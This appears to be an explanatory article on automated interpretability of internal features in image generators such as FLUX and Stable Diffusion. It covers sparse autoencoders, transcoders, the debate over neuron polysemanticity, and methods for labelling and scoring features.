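# Automated interpretability of internal features in image generation models

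## How image generators work inside, and why their features are studied automatically

Text-to-image models, such as those in the Stable Diffusion and FLUX families, are neural networks that turn a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Their developers chose the architecture and the training data but did not specify the intermediate steps that turn the words "blue cup" into a picture of one. Interpretability research tries to recover those steps from the numbers inside the network. One generator can yield more than a million internal features to examine, so researchers have begun to hand much of the labelling and testing to other AI systems, a practice called automated interpretability.

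### From noise to picture

Most current text-to-image generators are diffusion models. To train one, engineers mix random noise into an existing image and have the network estimate the noise. They repeat this with a huge number of images and at every noise level, from slight to pure noise. The trained network can then generate a new image by starting from pure noise and removing some of it in each pass. Each pass is called a denoising step, or timestep.

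Diffusion on raw pixels takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, estimated that training the strongest pixel-based models took 150 to 1,000 GPU-days, and noted that most of the bits in a digital image record imperceptible detail. In their method, an encoder compresses each training image into a latent, a smaller grid of numbers that keeps the visually important information. The diffusion network learns to denoise latents, and a decoder turns a finished latent back into pixels in a single pass. Generating an image from a prompt doesn't require the image encoder, because it starts from a random latent.

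The prompt enters through a text encoder, a separate language network that turns words into lists of numbers (vectors). Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX combine two of these, CLIP and T5, while Qwen-Image takes its text vectors from a vision-language model, as *DiTailed* (2026) notes. Training then minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\, t,\, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

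where $z_t$ is the noisy latent at timestep $t$, $\epsilon$ the noise that went into it, $y$ the prompt, $\tau$ the text encoder and $\epsilon_\theta$ the denoising network's estimate.

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use a variant called rectified flow, which joins image and noise by a straight line, $z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon$. The network predicts the direction of that line, $\epsilon - z_0$, and the sampler follows it backwards from $t=1$ (pure noise) to $t=0$. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, that they prefer a straight line because errors build up less along it, so sampling can take fewer steps. FLUX.1[schnell], the fast version of FLUX, takes four steps.

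Two older kinds of generator have no denoising steps, so a finding about which step a feature acts at has no direct counterpart in them. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is trained against a second network, which is itself trained to tell the GAN's images from real ones. The GAN then produces an image in one pass. Rombach and colleagues judged GANs hard to train and weak on varied data. An autoregressive generator produces an image piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones, much as a language model produces a sentence.

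### Two designs for the denoising network

Rombach and colleagues used a U-Net, a mostly convolutional network (it computes each value from a small neighbourhood of others) that shrinks the latent through a series of blocks and then enlarges it again. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL have this shape. The prompt reaches the U-Net by cross-attention:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

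Each location in the image has a query ($Q$), and each token of the prompt (a word or piece of a word) has a key ($K$) and a value ($V$). The location receives a weighted average of the values, with most weight on the tokens whose keys best match its query. The factor $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, keeps the products of queries and keys in a workable range. Information flows here only from text to image, and the text vectors stay the same from layer to layer.

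The diffusion transformer replaces the U-Net with a transformer that splits the latent into small patches and treats each patch as a token. Esser and colleagues extended this into the multimodal diffusion transformer (MM-DiT), which puts text tokens and image patches into one sequence. Text and image have separate weights, forming two "streams", but a joint attention operation covers all the tokens. Information can therefore pass in both directions between text and image, and the text representation changes from block to block. According to *Generative Models* (2026), this design nearly doubles the parameters per block, and the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the total number of tokens. Even so, most leading text-to-image models now use MM-DiT, according to *TIDE* (2026).

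In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) studied FLUX.1[schnell], which has 19 such double-stream blocks followed by 38 single-stream blocks that process text and image together. In a U-Net with cross-attention, a researcher looking for the concept "blue" after the text encoder needs to search only the image side. In FLUX, they need to search both the text and image sides, and the network may represent the word differently at block 3 than at block 15.

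### The working vocabulary

An activation is the set of numbers a network computes at one internal point for one input. In the double-stream blocks of FLUX.1, each patch or token has an activation of 3,072 numbers. A neuron is a single unit of the network and corresponds to one of those numbers.

A transformer block contains two kinds of component. Attention moves information between positions, and an attention head is one of several attention operations that run side by side in a block, each with its own weights. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on every position separately. It multiplies the activation by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number and multiplies by a second matrix, or $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. Both kinds of component add their output to a running total, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from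 the Inside*, a survey mostly about language models, write the state after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

with $h_0$ the input. The sum is what makes it possible to ask how much one component contributed. FLUX complicates it slightly by multiplying each contribution by a gate that depends on the timestep and on a summary vector of the prompt. At a given step, with a given prompt, the gates are constants and the sum still holds.

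Single neurons are poor units of meaning because many respond strongly to several unrelated things, a property known as polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents far more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions in activation space. Researchers therefore look for features, which Barez and colleagues define as structures in activation space that both predict a concept and are causally relevant to it. In practice, people use the word more loosely for any direction or unit they treat as representing one property of the image or prompt, and they leave tests of causal relevance to later experiments.

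In those experiments, called interventions, a researcher changes an internal value during generation and observes how the picture changes. Mazur and colleagues multiply a feature's activation by a number $\alpha$. A value between 0 and 1 weakens the feature, a value above 1 strengthens it, and a negative value reverses its contribution.

### One prompt, followed through the network

Given the prompt "a red apple and a blue cup", FLUX.1[schnell] generates a 512-by-512-pixel image starting from a random latent. The latent is a 32-by-32 grid of 1,024 patches, each of which will end up covering 16 by 16 pixels. Over the model's blocks, some patches take up information from "red" and "apple" and others from "blue" and "cup". Nothing in the architecture guarantees that each colour ends up on the right object. Researchers call this error colour leakage.

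| Stage | What happens | What a researcher can read | What a researcher can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoders | CLIP gives one summary vector; T5 gives a vector per token, and padding fills the sequence to 512 positions | The vectors for "red" and "blue" | One token's vector |
| Joint attention | Patches and tokens exchange information | How much weight a patch puts on "blue" | The output of one head |
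| MLPs, one per stream | Each position's activation goes through the MLP separately | Which features are active, and at which patches or tokens | The strength of a feature |
| Between denoising steps | The sampler updates the latent, and the network runs again | The half-finished latent | The latent, or the steps at which an intervention applies |
| Decoder | The final latent becomes pixels | The picture | The decoder's own activations |

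Mazur and colleagues used this prompt. They found that weak traces of "red" features from the text side contributed to a "blue" feature on the image side, and amplifying those traces turned the cup red on three of five random starts.

Generating one image produces about 350,000 separate vectors that could be examined, counting only the state of each of 1,536 positions after each of 57 blocks in each of 4 steps. Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), who present *DreamReader*, a software toolkit for such experiments on U-Net models, note that a text-to-image system offers more places to intervene than a language model because it chains several different networks together and runs one of them repeatedly.

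### What a feature "means"

Asking what a feature means involves at least three questions, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

To find out what activates a feature, researchers can run many prompts and look for what the strongest cases have in common. An image classifier receives a finished picture, so the images that activate its features are its inputs. A generator starts from noise, so "an image that activates the feature" means an image the generator was making when the feature was active. The prompt, the half-formed image or both may have activated it.

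Observing when a feature is active cannot show how it affects the picture. To find that out, a researcher has to generate images from the same prompt and random start, with and without an intervention on the feature, and compare them. A feature's effect can differ from what it responds to. In FLUX.1[schnell], when prompts asked for five objects, strengthening the features that respond to the word "five" moved the average count further from five, from 5.31 to 6.44.

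A feature's label, its description in words, can be wrong even when the evidence behind it is good. Mazur and colleagues found a text feature that is most active on prompts about Irish flags, Mexico and Santa, and suggested that the common factor is a palette of green, red and white. That is plausible, though the Irish flag has orange instead of red. The label "national symbols" would cover two of the three cases. Deciding between the two labels would require new prompts for which they predict different activity.

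Even a label that describes fairly well when a feature responds can be a poor guide to what happens when someone turns the feature up, as "the number five" is for those counting features. Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard for a neuron in a language model. They would call it a "blue" neuron only if it is strongly active on the word "blue", stays near zero elsewhere, and shifts the output towards or away from blue things when someone manipulates it. Much published labelling, for any kind of model, checks only the first of these conditions.

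### What the labels are for

The most immediate use of labelled features is diagnosing errors. Image generators miscount objects, paint them the wrong colour, and draw a cat when the prompt is "a room without a cat". The picture alone doesn't show which part of the network caused the error. With labelled features, a researcher can check whether the network represented "without". Mazur and colleagues found that FLUX.1[schnell] did represent it, on the text side, but that the information had almost no effect on the image. An engineer would fix that fault differently from one where the text encoder lost the word.

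Another reason to study features is to gain more control over the generated image. Prakash and colleagues observe that small changes in a prompt's wording can alter an image drastically. Some properties are also hard to control through the prompt. Adjusting a labelled feature is more direct, but it could also let someone insert content that a user or provider does not want, a risk both *DifFRACT* and *DreamReader* acknowledge.

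Auditors also want to find bias. Mazur and colleagues cite DiffLens, a 2025 study in which Shi and colleagues located features in the middle of a U-Net that drive gender, age and race bias in the output, then intervened on them. Prakash and colleagues hope for such audits but advise against basing high-stakes deployment decisions on them alone, because a feature may capture only part of a behaviour's cause and removing it can have side effects.

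### Why people cannot do it by hand

Mazur and colleagues extracted their features with transcoders, small auxiliary networks that split the work of an MLP into many separate parts. They trained one for each stream in each of 16 blocks, with 49,152 features in each:

$$16 \times 2 \times 49{,}152 = 1{,}572{,}864$$

They inspected roughly 2,000 of these features, about one in 790. At one minute per feature, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need 13 years to inspect the whole set, which leaves out 41 of the model's 57 blocks. The work also doesn't carry over to the next model. When the same group moved to FLUX.1[dev] and Stable Diffusion 3.5, they trained new transcoders and had to look for the corresponding features again.

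The 2,000 features were chosen using a ranking score that favoured sharp peaks of activity on some prompts and marked down features that were rarely among the most active. This is a sensible way to find good examples, but because they are not a random sample, nobody can infer from them how many of the other 1.57 million features would make sense to a person.

Testing effects takes even more human time, because people have to look at the images. Ten intervention experiments in the study required judgements on 4,099 pairs of images, with three annotators per pair for 1,524 of them.

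Some of this work is already automatic. To find out what activates a feature, Mazur and colleagues ran 100,000 prompts through the generator and had a computer keep the five that activated each feature most strongly. A person then looks at those five and tries to say what they share, which is the slow part.

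## Extracting features from an image generator

Researchers must choose which numbers inside the network to treat as features before a person or program can interpret them. Neurons are the simplest choice because they are already part of the network, but if the superposition hypothesis is right, each neuron helps represent many properties. This overlap causes the network few problems because any one patch of an image shows only a few properties at a time, but a researcher who examines a single neuron across many images sees a mixture of properties.

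One neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers of the same network. The autoencoders revealed curve detectors that were missing from the set already known from single neurons, and they split some mixed neurons into parts that were easier to understand.

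### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. An encoder works out how strongly each feature is present, and a decoder adds the features back together. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, write the two halves as

$$s = \sigma\left(W^{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{act}}\right), \qquad \hat{h} = W^{\text{dec}} s + b_{\text{pre}}$$

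where $h$ is the activation, $s$ holds one coefficient per feature, and the columns of $W^{\text{dec}}$ are the features themselves. The function $\sigma$ sets most coefficients to zero, and the $b$ terms are learned offsets. Training pushes $\hat{h}$ towards $h$ by minimising $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$. Nobody supplies a list of properties to look for.

Take a layer with only two neurons and the activation $h = (2.6,\ 1.8)$. Suppose the dictionary has four features: "red" $(0.6,\ 0.8)$, "round" $(0.8,\ -0.6)$, "metal" $(-1,\ 0)$ and "striped" $(0,\ -1)$. With zero offsets, and an encoder that multiplies $h$ by each feature in turn, the four scores are 3, 1, −2.6 and −1.8. Keeping the two largest gives

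$$3\,(0.6,\ 0.8) + 1\,(0.8,\ -0.6) = (2.6,\ 1.8)$$

so the patch is strongly red and somewhat round. The first neuron alone reads 2.6, of which 1.8 comes from "red" and 0.8 from "round", and nothing in that single number separates the two. Real features overlap more than these do, and real reconstructions are only approximate.

Several methods make $s$ sparse. An L1 penalty adds $\lambda \sum_i |s_i|$ to the loss, which discourages active features but also shrinks the coefficients that remain nonzero. In the toy case with $\lambda = 0.2$, the loss is lowest with coefficients of 2.9 and 0.9 instead of 3 and 1, so the rebuilt activation falls slightly short. TopK keeps the $k$ largest coefficients and zeroes the rest, which removes both the shrinkage and the need to tune $\lambda$, but it uses as many features for a patch of empty sky as for a crowded street. BatchTopK keeps the largest coefficients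 across a batch of activations, so the number per activation averages $k$ but can vary.

An SAE can reconstruct activations well without learning a good dictionary of features. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of FLUX.1[schnell]. The SAEs explained more than 60% of the variance in the activations, even though over 99% of their features were dead, meaning that they almost never became active. Most of the variance in FLUX lies in a few dozen directions, and fewer than 1,000 live features were enough to cover them. To reduce the number of dead features, the researchers whitened the activations before training, which meant rotating them into uncorrelated components and rescaling each component to the same variance. The share of dead features fell below 30%. Rescaling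 without the rotation worked about as well.

### What Surkov and colleagues extracted from SDXL Turbo

SDXL Turbo is a version of SDXL that its developers trained to produce an image in one to four steps. Its U-Net has 11 transformer blocks through which the prompt enters by cross-attention. Surkov and colleagues picked the four with the most influence on the picture, named down.2.1, mid.0, up.0.0 and up.0.1 after their places in the network. They wanted to know what each block contributes, so they gave the SAE the block's update and left out the running total:

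$$\Delta D_{ij} = D^{\text{out}}_{ij} - D^{\text{in}}_{ij}$$

Here $i$ and $j$ mark a location on a 16-by-16 grid. One-step generations from 1.5 million prompts gave 384 million such vectors per block. Each block has its own SAE, shared across all 256 locations, so each feature comes with a map of where in the picture it is active. This map is very useful for labelling.

The group used dictionaries of 5,120 features, four times the length of the vectors, with $k = 160$ for most of its analysis. Explained variance rose steadily with $k$ and tended to rise with dictionary size, so the group could not use it to choose either value. A larger $k$ also gives a person more features to interpret at each location. After examining the features and switching them on and off, the group concluded that different blocks specialise in composition, detail and style.

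Surkov and colleagues trained the SAEs only on one-step generation, then applied them without retraining to four-step generation in SDXL Turbo and 20-step generation in a different model, the original SDXL. On 100 random images, explained variance stayed high throughout, and the coefficients at each step closely resembled those at the step before. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to avoid training a new SAE for every setting. However, an SAE can reconstruct activations well even if its features change meaning between early and late steps, and comparing only neighbouring steps would miss a gradual change. Interventions provide better evidence, since the same features produced recognisable changes in SDXL's images.

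### Activations that change from step to step

A layer's activations change in spread and content from one denoising step to the next, so an SAE that treats all steps alike has to fit several distributions at once. Reusing a one-step dictionary, as Surkov and colleagues did, takes the least work. At the other extreme, researchers can train one dictionary per step. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, credit this approach to Tinaz and colleagues, who then matched features across steps. The matching is necessary because feature 40 in one dictionary has no relation to feature 40 in the next.

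*TIDE* keeps a single dictionary and supplies the timestep to it. Before encoding, a small network adjusts the activation:

$$x_{\text{mod}} = x \cdot (1 + \text{scale}(t)) + \text{shift}(t)$$

The scale and shift can bring activations from noisy and clean steps into a common range without changing the rest of the SAE. In tests on 28 layers of PixArt, a diffusion transformer, they lowered the mean squared error on held-out data from 0.0123 to 0.0102 and raised the cosine similarity between original and rebuilt activations from 0.935 to 0.944. Training on a random sixteenth of each image's tokens, without any timestep information, gave a higher similarity of 0.962. On this evidence, timestep conditioning helps modestly with image activations. It made a bigger difference on the text side of FLUX. When Mazur and colleagues removed it from their transcoders there, the error doubled, or the transcoders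 needed several times as many active features.

Yeung and colleagues raised a different objection, that TIDE and a shared dictionary still give each step its own set of coefficients, which don't show when a property first appeared. If an SAE is trained instead on the activations from all the steps joined into one long vector, it uses its features to represent content that merely persists, because most of what a layer holds at one step carries over to the next.

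Their method, ReSAE, removes the carried-over part first. For each location, it fits a linear prediction of the activation at step $i$ from the one before and keeps what the prediction misses:

$$r_i = a_i - (W_i\, a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

The SAE then receives the first activation followed by the residuals, $[a_0, r_1, \dots, r_{T-1}]$. Suppose the handle of a cup appears between the second and third recorded steps and stays. The raw activations contain the handle from the third step to the last, so a feature for it has to cover all of those steps. If the linear prediction carries the handle forward correctly, the residuals contain it only at the transition from the second step to the third.

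The group tested this on the middle block of Stable Diffusion 1.5, recording activations at six points along a 50-step generation. Linear prediction from the true previous activation explained 67% of the variance at the later points. At matched sparsity, ReSAE explained 31% of the variance in the residuals, compared with 18% for an SAE trained on the raw sequence. ReSAE explained less of the variance in the raw activations (47% compared with 58%), as the group had predicted mathematically. For about 59% of ReSAE's features, at least three-fifths of the squared change occurred in a single transition, compared with 37% for the raw-sequence SAE. The group also switched the prompt partway through generation and reports that it could identify when the switch happened from the ReSAE features that changed most.

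ReSAE is useful for studying when something entered the image. However, its encoder needs the whole sequence, so it cannot compute a feature's coefficient until the image is finished. A timestep-conditioned dictionary is better for monitoring features during generation.

### Coarse and fine features

The choice of layer affects what kind of feature is extracted. In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram trained a separate TopK SAE, with $k = 32$, for each layer and timestep they studied. They fed real photographs with added noise into Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an empty prompt, and pooled the activations over each image. Their features therefore describe whole images, and come from the model processing photographs rather than generating images from scratch.

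To measure how specific the features were, Kim and colleagues took the ten images that most activated each feature, computed the standard deviation of their class labels, and averaged the result over 1,000 features. A low standard deviation means that a feature tends to respond to one class. The table gives the results from the bottleneck, at the middle of the U-Net, through three successive blocks of its upsampling half.

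| Photographs | Bottleneck | up_ft0 | up_ft1 | up_ft2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 9.48 | 9.90 | 8.59 | 9.67 |
| Caltech-101 (varied objects) | 9.35 | 15.65 | 21.33 | 25.61 |
| ImageNet | 25.35 | 29.10 | 34.30 | 36.38 |

For varied objects, the bottleneck does best by a wide margin, probably because overall shape is enough to tell an elephant from a sailing ship. For cat and dog breeds, up_ft1 has the lowest number. Example features fit this pattern. On the pet photographs, the bottleneck had features for side views of dogs and for animals on a blanket, up_ft1 had features for Persian cats and Newfoundlands, and up_ft2 had features for grass backgrounds.

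The figures for pets are somewhat suspect because they depend on arbitrary class numbers. A feature that mixes breeds 3 and 4 scores as purer than one that mixes breeds 3 and 30. Ten pictures drawn at random from the dataset's 37 breeds would score about 10, close to every figure in that row. A separate test is more convincing. Kim and colleagues trained small classifiers on the same activations, and these named the breed correctly 88.6% of the time from up_ft1 and 70.0% from the bottleneck.

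Feature purity also depended on the timestep, which runs from 0 for a clean image to 1,000 for pure noise. Breed features at up_ft1 were purest at timestep 25. Object features at the bottleneck were purest at 200, with a score of 8.17 (lower is purer), and much less pure at 500, with a score of 16.65. Fine distinctions seem to need a nearly clean image, while coarse ones survive some noise. In a diffusion transformer, the middle blocks held the most breed-specific features, and Kim and colleagues found less location-specific information in the transformer than in the U-Net. A researcher looking for a "spaniel" feature should search different layers from one looking for a "side view" feature, and failing to find a feature at one layer is weak evidence that other layers lack it.

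### Predicting a layer's output, or storing its activations

An SAE describes the activation at one point. A transcoder describes what an MLP does, by predicting the MLP's output from its input. Writing $m = \text{MLP}(x)$, the two objectives that Mazur and colleagues compared are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert m - \text{Dec}(\text{Enc}(m)) \rVert^2}{\text{Var}(m)} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \text{Enc}(m) \rVert_1$$

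$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{transcoder}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert m - \text{Dec}(\text{Enc}(x)) \rVert^2}{\text{Var}(m)} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \text{Enc}(x) \rVert_1$$

Only the encoder's input differs. Dividing by the variance puts blocks with large and small outputs on the same scale. After each update, the group also rescaled every decoder column to length one. Otherwise, training could lower the L1 penalty by shrinking the coefficients and enlarging the features to compensate.

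A transcoder feature has one vector that reads from the MLP's input and another that writes to its output, which lets researchers trace influence from feature to feature across the MLP. Mazur and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs on the MLPs at blocks 6, 12 and 18 of FLUX.1[schnell]. For the image stream and the text stream at each block, they trained three of each, with the same architecture and timestep conditioning, at increasing values of $\lambda$. At equal numbers of active features, the transcoders' error was the same or slightly lower in all six cases, even though an SAE's encoder receives the vector it has to reconstruct and a transcoder's does not. The comparison did not test SAEs that read the residual stream or a whole block's update, as those of Shabalin and of Surkov do.

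Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA) does without a trained encoder and decoder altogether. Its dictionary consists of activations that the network actually produced. The algorithm goes through the data and tries to rebuild each activation from the entries stored so far. If the error exceeds a threshold, it adds that activation to the dictionary:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t \cup \{\, x : \text{error}(x, W_t) > \text{threshold} \,\}$$

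A search procedure called gradient pursuit finds the coefficients for a new activation by picking a few dictionary entries that together fit it well. Building such a dictionary takes minutes, and every entry can be traced to a specific patch of an image.

Shabalin and colleagues compared ITDA with SAEs at block 18 of FLUX.1[schnell]. ITDA generally gave better reconstructions at similar dictionary sizes, and the two methods had about equal automated scores for how well short labels fitted their features. When the researchers looked through the features themselves, they found that ITDA entries mostly stood for general attributes such as colours, textures and regions, whereas SAE features more often stood for objects such as hats and faces. The scores did not reflect this difference, which probably matters more than reconstruction error to someone who wants to remove a hat from a picture.

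### Are learned dictionaries needed at all?

All these methods start from the premise that neurons are too mixed to study directly. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, disputes this premise. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and co-wrote some of the research that made the premise popular. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 detects V-shaped outlines, which cat faces and car fronts share. He thinks much of what looked like arbitrary mixing comes from neurons extending from one meaning to related ones during training. He gives the example of a language model neuron that first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and then to "do it yourself". He blames faults in InceptionV1's architecture for its illegible late layers. He retrained the network with later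 architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same data, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret.

The image models behind these figures are classifiers. His other main evidence comes from language models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main function, and he reports similar results for the much larger Kimi K3. He puts the figure for the older GPT-2 XL at about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, compared with 1.7% in his 2023 project, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

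Much of that rise comes from a change in the criterion, as thezvi also points out in *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on the essay. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the 2023 project counted a GPT-2 neuron only if a short explanation captured more than half the variance in its activity, and 5,203 of some 307,000 neurons passed. Having "one main meaning" is a looser requirement. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, similarly objected in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look mixed to him. Cammarata concedes that his percentages depend on the threshold, especially on how many weak activations one counts.

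Even if each neuron had one meaning, a property might still be spread over many neurons, and a dictionary would then be the more direct way to find it. Gorton's extra curve detectors are an example from the same network that Cammarata revisits. They come from its early layers, so Cammarata's account of what went wrong in the late layers doesn't explain them.

The most direct evidence on an image generator favours SAE features over neurons. Shabalin and colleagues found that MLP neurons at block 18 of FLUX.1[schnell] generally scored lower than SAE features on automated interpretability, though a few neurons that were active on connected areas of the image with a fixed meaning scored extremely well. Surkov and colleagues found that SAE features allowed more finely graded edits in SDXL Turbo than neurons did.

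Neither result refutes Cammarata. The FLUX comparison took its neurons from inside an MLP and its features from the residual stream, so it changed the location as well as the method. A language model also wrote each neuron's label from the images that most activated it. Cammarata argues that weak tools make a coherent neuron look incoherent, which could have happened here. For now, the FLUX scores are a better guide to image generators than audits of classifiers and language models, and a learned dictionary is a safer starting point than neurons. A better-controlled test would use the same tools to label the neurons and the transcoder features of the same FLUX MLP, then check both sets of labels on new images.

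## Labelling a feature from the images that activate it

Each feature in a trained dictionary has an index number but no label. A researcher can label a feature by collecting the images that activate it most strongly and describing what they have in common. Researchers automated much of this work for GANs years before anyone trained sparse autoencoders on diffusion models.

### Matching units to object names

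Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, labelled units in Progressive GANs, each of which generates one kind of scene, such as living rooms or churches. A unit here is one channel of a convolutional layer, and it produces a small grid of activations for each image. The method enlarges this grid to the size of the picture and marks every pixel where the activation exceeds a threshold. A separate segmentation network marks the pixels that belong to each of 336 object classes, 29 object parts and 25 materials. The unit takes the name of the class whose pixels overlap best with its own, by a measure called intersection over union (IoU):

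$$\text{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,\lvert (r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \wedge s_c(x) \rvert}{\mathbb{E}_z\,\lvert (r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \vee s_c(x) \rvert}$$

Here $r_u^{\uparrow}$ is the enlarged grid of unit $u$, $t_{u,c}$ is the threshold, $s_c(x)$ marks class $c$ in the generated image $x$, and $\mathbb{E}_z$ is an average over random inputs. The group set each threshold at the level where the unit's marked pixels were most informative about the class. A perfect match has an IoU of 1. In a dining-room GAN, one unit matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, even though the tables varied in colour, material, shape and viewpoint.

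Bau and colleagues treated a label as confident if its IoU was above 0.05. This threshold is low, because a unit active on a random tenth of each picture would score 0.01/0.19, or about 0.053, against any class that also covered a tenth of the picture.

They therefore compared the labels with human ones. For each of 512 units in one layer of a living-room GAN, five to nine crowd workers gave a one- or two-word description of the highlighted patches in the most activating images. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions were the same word. The automatic method had a confident label for 154 of these units, and its label matched the workers' word for 104. Most of the other labels were close, such as "ottoman" for "sofa". In a second round, a majority of raters judged the automatic label accurate for 149 of the 154 units. This is a good result, but it excludes the 311 units on which the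 workers did not agree, where a confident automatic label is most suspect.

For the remaining 47 of the 201 units, people agreed on a word but the method had no confident label. Some of these units had no matching class in the segmentation network, such as one that was active on the white bars at the top and bottom of letterboxed pictures. Bau and colleagues had extended the list of classes with the top, bottom, left and right halves of each object, but a fixed list cannot express a relation such as "grass near animals".

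### Writing a description for each unit

Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, replaced the list with free text. Their method, MILAN, represents a unit by the 15 images that activate it most, each with a mask that shows where. A captioning network, trained on human descriptions of such sets, proposes up to 50 candidates. MILAN then ranks them by

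$$\text{score}(d) = \log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

where $E$ is the set of masked images, $p(d \mid E)$ is the estimated probability that a person would describe that set with the words $d$, and $p(d)$ is the probability that a person would use those words for any unit at all. The second term favours specific descriptions over ones that fit almost anything.

One unit in a scene classifier is active on grass near animals but not on other grass. Suppose the captioner gives "grass" a probability of 0.10 for this unit and 0.05 for units in general, and gives "grass near animals" 0.06 and 0.0001. (These numbers are invented.) With $\lambda = 0.2$, the value the group used, "grass" scores −2.30 + 0.60 = −1.70 and "grass near animals" scores −2.81 + 1.84 = −0.97. MILAN therefore picks the longer phrase, whereas an ordinary captioner would pick "grass".

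To train MILAN, the group collected 60,000 descriptions of about 20,000 units in seven networks. Nearly 9,000 of the units came from two versions of BigGAN, an image generator. The group compared MILAN's output with human descriptions using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. On an image classifier it had not trained on, MILAN scored 0.38, compared with 0.24 for the earlier overlap method. On new units from a BigGAN it had trained on, it scored about 0.5. When trained on classifiers alone, it scored 0.34 on BigGAN, so what it learned from classifiers transferred only partly to the generator.

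MILAN can in principle generate any phrase, but it learned from the phrases those annotators wrote. It labelled one classifier unit "noodle dishes" where a person had written "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects". It labelled a BigGAN unit "similar color patterns" where a person had written "sea life". *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating such descriptions, identifies MILAN's dependence on a hand-collected dataset as a limit on where it can be useful.

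Even imperfect labels were somewhat useful. Hernandez and colleagues trained an image classifier on pictures that often had the class name written in a corner, then tested it on pictures with misleading names. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units examined. Deleting 13 of these units raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. The gain was 3.1 points when the group chose how many units to delete without using the misleading pictures. The same procedure without the labels gained less than one point.

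### One model as both explainer and scorer

General-purpose vision-language models can describe a set of images without a special training set like MILAN's. Shabalin and colleagues used one, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, to label features in FLUX.1[schnell]. They labelled features from an SAE at block 18, which has 64,000 features with 64 active at a time. For comparison, they also labelled ITDA entries and MLP neurons.

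The pipeline first finds the images that most strongly activate a feature and overlays the activations in blue. The group trained most of its SAEs at 256 by 256 pixels, where FLUX has a grid of only 16 by 16 patches, so the blue areas are coarse. The explainer then receives these images and has to write down which parts of each are blue before it proposes a common pattern. This order should make the explainer less likely to base its label on one or two striking images.

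The scorer then receives a single painted image and the label, and rates the label's accuracy from 0 to 1. The group instructed it to be "very critical" and to give vague or general descriptions a low score. SAE features tied with ITDA entries on these scores and generally beat neurons. The group reports the scores as histograms, without averages or sample sizes in the text, so it's hard to say how much lower the neurons scored.

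It's also unclear how much a high score proves. The scorer is given images with the blue paint on them, so it only has to judge whether the label fits the painted area. The paper doesn't describe any test images on which the feature was inactive. A label such as "patterned fabric" could fit the blue area in every image and still be poor, because the feature might not activate on most patterned fabric. The instruction to mark down vague labels guards against this only if Gemini can recognise a vague label without a counterexample.

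### Scoring a label by detection

Detection scoring tests a label on images that do not activate the feature as well as images that do. Researchers developed it for language models because it requires less computation than having a model predict how strongly a neuron responds to every token. For an image feature, the scorer receives the label and a mixture of these images, without activation maps, and selects the ones that fit the label. The researcher then compares the selections with the feature's actual activity.

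Suppose a feature is active on blue cups, and the explainer has labelled it "cups". The test set contains 20 images, ten of which activate the feature. The other ten are random images, one of which happens to include a white cup. The scorer accepts all ten active images and the white cup. Three common measures are then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{10}{11} = 0.91, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{10}{10} = 1.00, \qquad \text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{10}{10} + \frac{9}{10}\right) = 0.95$$

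Precision is the share of accepted images that activate the feature, and recall is the share of activating images that the scorer accepts. Balanced accuracy is the average of the scorer's accuracy on activating images and its accuracy on non-activating images.

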